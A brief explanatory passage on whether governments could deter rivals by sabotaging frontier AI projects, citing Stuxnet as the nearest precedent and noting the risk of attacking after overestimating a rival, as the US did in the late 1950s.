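No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's frontier AI project, so the theory remains untested. The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm generally attributed to the United States and Israel, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. It delayed Iran's nuclear programme but didn't stop it.

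Deterrence of this kind also requires each side to know roughly how close the other is, which is hard when some models are unreleased and estimates conflict. A government that overestimated its rival, as the US government did in the late 1950s, might attack a project that posed no threat.
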